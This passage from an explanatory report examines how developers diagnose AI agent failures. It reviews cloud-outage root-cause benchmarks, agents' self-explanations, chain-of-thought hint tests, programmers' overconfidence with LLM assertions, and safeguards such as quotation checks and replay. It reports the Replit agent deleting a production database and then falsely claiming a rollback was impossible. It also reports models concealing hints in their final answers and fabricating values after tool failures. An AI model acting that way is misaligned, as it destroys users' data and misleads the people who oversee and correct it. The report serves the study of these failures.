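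The table shows four of the ten combinations of agent and model that Lu and colleagues tested:

| Agent and model | Named a right service | Edge F1 when right | Edge F1 when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| mABC, Qwen 3.5 Plus | 42.6% | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Claude Code, Qwen 3.5 Plus | 79.6% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen 3.5 Plus | 79.2% | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 0.67 | 0.37 |

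Switching ThinkDepth.ai to Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the share of correct services by 10.8 percentage points but hardly changed how well the agent explained the cases it got right. These models date from early 2026, so newer ones may do better. An incomplete path is also a less serious error than a false one, since an agent may leave out a link it didn't need to check. But an engineer needs to know the links to stop a fault from spreading.

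The models' wrong diagnoses had different weaknesses. Sonnet misinterpreted the monitoring data in 86% of its failures with ThinkDepth.ai, for example by confusing the service that made a call with the one that received it. Qwen more often left out a check. In 68% of its failures, it claimed a link without testing it, and in 44% it took silence or missing data as a sign that a service was healthy.

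A scoring method can hide such errors. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) describes an outage in which users could not upload files. The model correctly identified file upload as the affected component but attributed the outage to a generic problem with a "backend service, API, or database". The real cause was a changed setting in the system that distributes traffic between servers. The answer still scored highly because the automatic metrics counted the words it shared with the reference answer.

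Coding agents can also reach a correct patch through a chaotic or unverified process. According to *DataTrace* (2026), an earlier analysis found this in 0.5% to 23.2% of runs that passed their tests, depending on the model.

### An agent's account of its own failure

Developers can also ask the agent what went wrong, but its answer may be wrong. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin. In a post quoted by the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that the agent had claimed that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He then found that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, but both accounts agree that he got the data back, so the agent's claim was false. Someone who believed it might have given up on recoverable data.

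Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode for the agent. Separating the databases limits the damage whatever an agent's reason for deleting data, so Replit could make that fix without an accurate explanation from the agent.

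*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives reasons to distrust an agent's explanation of its own run. A language model has no access to the internal computation that produced its earlier output, and it generates an explanation as it does any other text. It may also generate what users seem to want to hear. When an agent explains its run afterwards, it is therefore mostly interpreting the record, as a separate judge would.

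An agent may read its own trace less accurately than a separate judge would. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment on mathematical and logical reasoning in which researchers took a wrong claim from a model's own thoughts and presented the identical text as coming from a user, a tool or stored memory. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was attributed to one of these sources than when it appeared as their own thought. This suggests giving the trace to a fresh model, though the experiment tested single claims rather than whole runs.

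Researchers often plant a hint to test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects what drove its answer. In the version described in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model first answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then repeat the question and add that a Stanford professor favours a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning reflects the hint.

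*Lie to Me* (2026) compares what reasoning models write while thinking with what they write in their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints 93.0% of the time in its thinking but never in its answers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged them 97.8% of the time in its thinking and 5.3% of the time in its answers. These models were among the most extreme tested, but they show how much can be lost if a trace stores an agent's messages but not its thinking.

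The hint test has limits. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model may mention a hint in a final check although the hint played no part in the reasoning. Leaving out one influence also doesn't make the rest of an account false. If the refund agent writes that it deducted 25% because the policy required it, that explanation is true but incomplete. The agent can't report that the search tool ranks old documents first unless it has seen evidence of that.

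### How well programmers spot a wrong explanation

A wrong explanation does little harm if its readers notice the error. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each saw up to ten short functions, each with an assertion (a line of code that checks whether the function's result is right) written by a language model. About half of the assertions were wrong.

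The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, about the rate expected from guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. They spent an average of 123 seconds on the wrong assertions they caught and 97 seconds on those they accepted. More experienced programmers did no better.

In the most extreme example, the function returned the elements common to two lists. One assertion looked reasonable but failed when the first list contained duplicates. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion accepted it.

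Some assertions came with a plain-language comment explaining them. Kaufman and colleagues had expected comments to help, but even accurate ones did not significantly improve programmers' accuracy. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, programmers were right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.7% with no comment, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy was significantly lower with incomplete comments than with exact ones, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.037) and the researchers made several comparisons. Incomplete comments also raised confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5, which is a more certain result.

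An older experiment was more favourable to explanations. *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023) presents AutoSD, a system that proposes a cause for a bug, tests it with a debugger, and writes a patch. Twenty students and professional developers each reviewed six patches, two of which were wrong, and saw AutoSD's explanation for three of the six.

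Reviewers judged seven of the study's 12 patches more accurately with AutoSD's explanations than without them, and two less accurately. The explanations helped them judge both of the wrong patches from real projects. On one other patch, however, the reviewers who answered incorrectly had accepted AutoSD's reasoning without much scrutiny. Only about five people reviewed each patch with an explanation and about five without, so one person's answer could change a group's accuracy on a patch by about 20 percentage points.

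AutoSD's explanations may have helped more than the comments in Kaufman and colleagues' study because AutoSD's included the results of running the code, which gave reviewers something to check. The comments only restated the assertion in words.

Trust is a poor measure of whether people use an explanation well. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 people reviewed code with an AI system's recommendations. Trust was highest with the most detailed explanations, but people rejected the recommendations more often with these than with moderately detailed ones. The study did not vary whether the recommendations were right, so it can't show whether the extra rejections were good decisions.

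*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations made people rely more on an AI system, whether or not it was right. People also relied on it more when its output took more work to check. An agent's trace can take a lot of work to check, so developers may be especially likely to accept a diagnosis without checking it. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) reports that some programmers validate generated code only by asking the model to explain it.

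### Safeguards and what they cost

A developer can require a quotation from the trace for every claim in a diagnosis. An ordinary program can then check, with very little computation, that each quotation appears in the trace, which catches invented evidence. The requirement would also help catch the false claim that the document store had no current refund policy, because the judge would have to quote search results that list a current policy.

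An explanation can cite accurate figures and still reach a wrong conclusion. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), three models explained 20 actions that were demonstrably wrong. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of them, and Gemini justified 19, for instance by presenting a mistake as caution about costs. The figures they cited were correct, so a program that checked only the figures would have passed every one of these justifications. The sample was small, and the models are old.

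Lu and colleagues tested DiagGuard, a fuller safeguard, on cloud outages. One part shows the agent what data exists before it starts. The other has the agent check for missing evidence at the beginning and make its answer consistent with the evidence at the end. Accuracy rose in all 14 combinations of agent, model and benchmark, by 3.5 to 35.1 points. On one benchmark of 400 incidents, it rose from 43.5% to 52.5%, while the cost per incident rose from $0.09 to $0.16. The first part alone reached 48.0% for $0.10. But the agents did not misread the data any less often, so a person still has to check the interpretation.

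Asking a judge for rival hypotheses may stop it from settling on its first idea. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) had six open models diagnose cloud faults, then used GPT-5 to label errors in about 3,000 of the records. Models that fixated on one hypothesis early were at least 45% less likely to identify the fault's location or type correctly. This is a correlation, and harder cases may cause both fixation and wrong answers.

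Each model also had to give three ranked hypotheses. On the smaller of two systems, Qwen 3 (32B) answering in a single pass put the right location first in 36% of cases and somewhere in its list in 52%. The accuracy of random guessing would have risen more, from 10% to 30%, so the extra hypotheses helped little there. On the larger system, counting all three hypotheses raised accuracy from 7% to 22%, compared with 2% to 5% for guessing. Riddell and colleagues noticed that models often gave weak second and third hypotheses because the task required them.

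Rival explanations are more useful if the judge says what would distinguish them. For the refund run, "the current policy is missing" and "the search tool ranks it too low" would lead to different search results, which a developer can look up in a minute. Programmers also seem to reject wrong assertions by looking for counterexamples. Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud. In 18 of the 29 cases where the programmers judged an assertion wrong, they used an input that would break it. When they relied at least partly on intuition, they misjudged the assertion in 7 of 12 cases.

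A judge should also be allowed to answer "unknown". *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that when a tool failed, agents made up a value or invented a reason for withholding it in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Adding one sentence that named a failure state for the agent to report cut this rate about tenfold, and the same sentence worked in three other scaffolds. This evidence applies only indirectly to judges, because recognizing that a tool returned nothing is easier than recognizing that a trace is compatible with several causes.

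An "unknown" verdict is most useful when the judge also lists the missing information. If the refund trace kept only the title of the opened document, the judge could list the full search results as missing, and the developer could start recording them. Allowing "unknown" does leave some failures unexplained. A judge that always answers "unknown" never gives a wrong cause, so a team has to measure how often the judge gives a cause as well as how often the cause is right.

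Repeating a diagnosis can reveal that it was a guess, but agreement doesn't prove it right. In the simulated back office described earlier, the models that agreed most often with the others were not reliably the best at repair. Lu and colleagues' unaided agent found the right service in 43.5% of single attempts. With five attempts per incident, it found the right service at least once in 62.3% of incidents. The five attempts cost about $0.45 per incident, and someone still has to recognize which answer is right.

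A second opinion is more useful if it comes from a different method. Lu and colleagues compared how often each kind of error occurred in wrong diagnoses. The mix of errors was more similar when the same agent design used two different models (an average similarity of 0.95 out of 1) than between different designs (0.77). Changing the design may therefore make a second opinion more independent than changing the model would, although the comparison doesn't show whether the errors occurred in the same incidents.

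Replay is the most direct test, and the developer can adapt it to each kind of error. They test the named step by changing it and comparing the result with a placebo replay. They test the reason by changing one suspected cause at a time, for example by uploading another copy of the current policy or correcting the search ranking. They should also test the repair they intend to make, on both the failed run and held-out tasks. Rerunning the unchanged agent on the same message 20 times would show that the failure was rare.

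The model should run its experiments rather than predict their results, because AutoSD's confidence was a useful signal only when it rested on real results. If AutoSD declared its debugging finished after seeing real results, its patches were 12.4 percentage points more likely to pass the tests than if it did not. When the model invented the results, its patches were 11 points less likely to pass after such a declaration.

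Developers don't have to replay every diagnosis. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would also accept validating a diagnostic method on a representative set of replayed failures and reporting its accuracy. The online shop could replay 50 diagnoses, each with five corrected and five placebo continuations. Those 500 runs would give it a rough idea of how far to trust the judge on similar failures. It would have to repeat this whenever the agent changed substantially.

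### Whether a wrong explanation can still help

A wrong explanation may still lead a developer to the real fault. A developer who is told that the refund agent miscalculated at step 8 may check the arithmetic, ask where the 25% came from, and find the withdrawn policy. Some AutoSD participants used explanations this way, working out their own view of a patch before comparing it with the explanation. One likened the explanation to a "rubber duck", an object that programmers talk to while thinking through a problem. The experiments on prompt optimization showed that automated editors can benefit from wrong feedback too.

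This works only if the developer keeps searching. Participants in Kaufman and colleagues' study spent less time on the wrong assertions they accepted than on those they caught, and were just as confident. A convincing wrong explanation could therefore lead a developer to stop searching too early, especially if the next run happens to succeed. Even a careful developer loses time on a false lead, and may leave behind an unnecessary instruction that affects later tasks.

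Teams can keep some of the benefit by having engineers write down their own suspected cause before they see the judge's. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites research which found that making people engage with a task first reduced overreliance but took more effort. The judge's explanation could then come with a check that might refute it, such as "look at the arithmetic in step 8".

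None of the studies of agent debugging tools described earlier deliberately gave developers a wrong explanation, so they can't show how often wrong explanations help. The experiment proposed earlier would help answer this, because it compares developers who get an explanation of a different failure with developers who get none.
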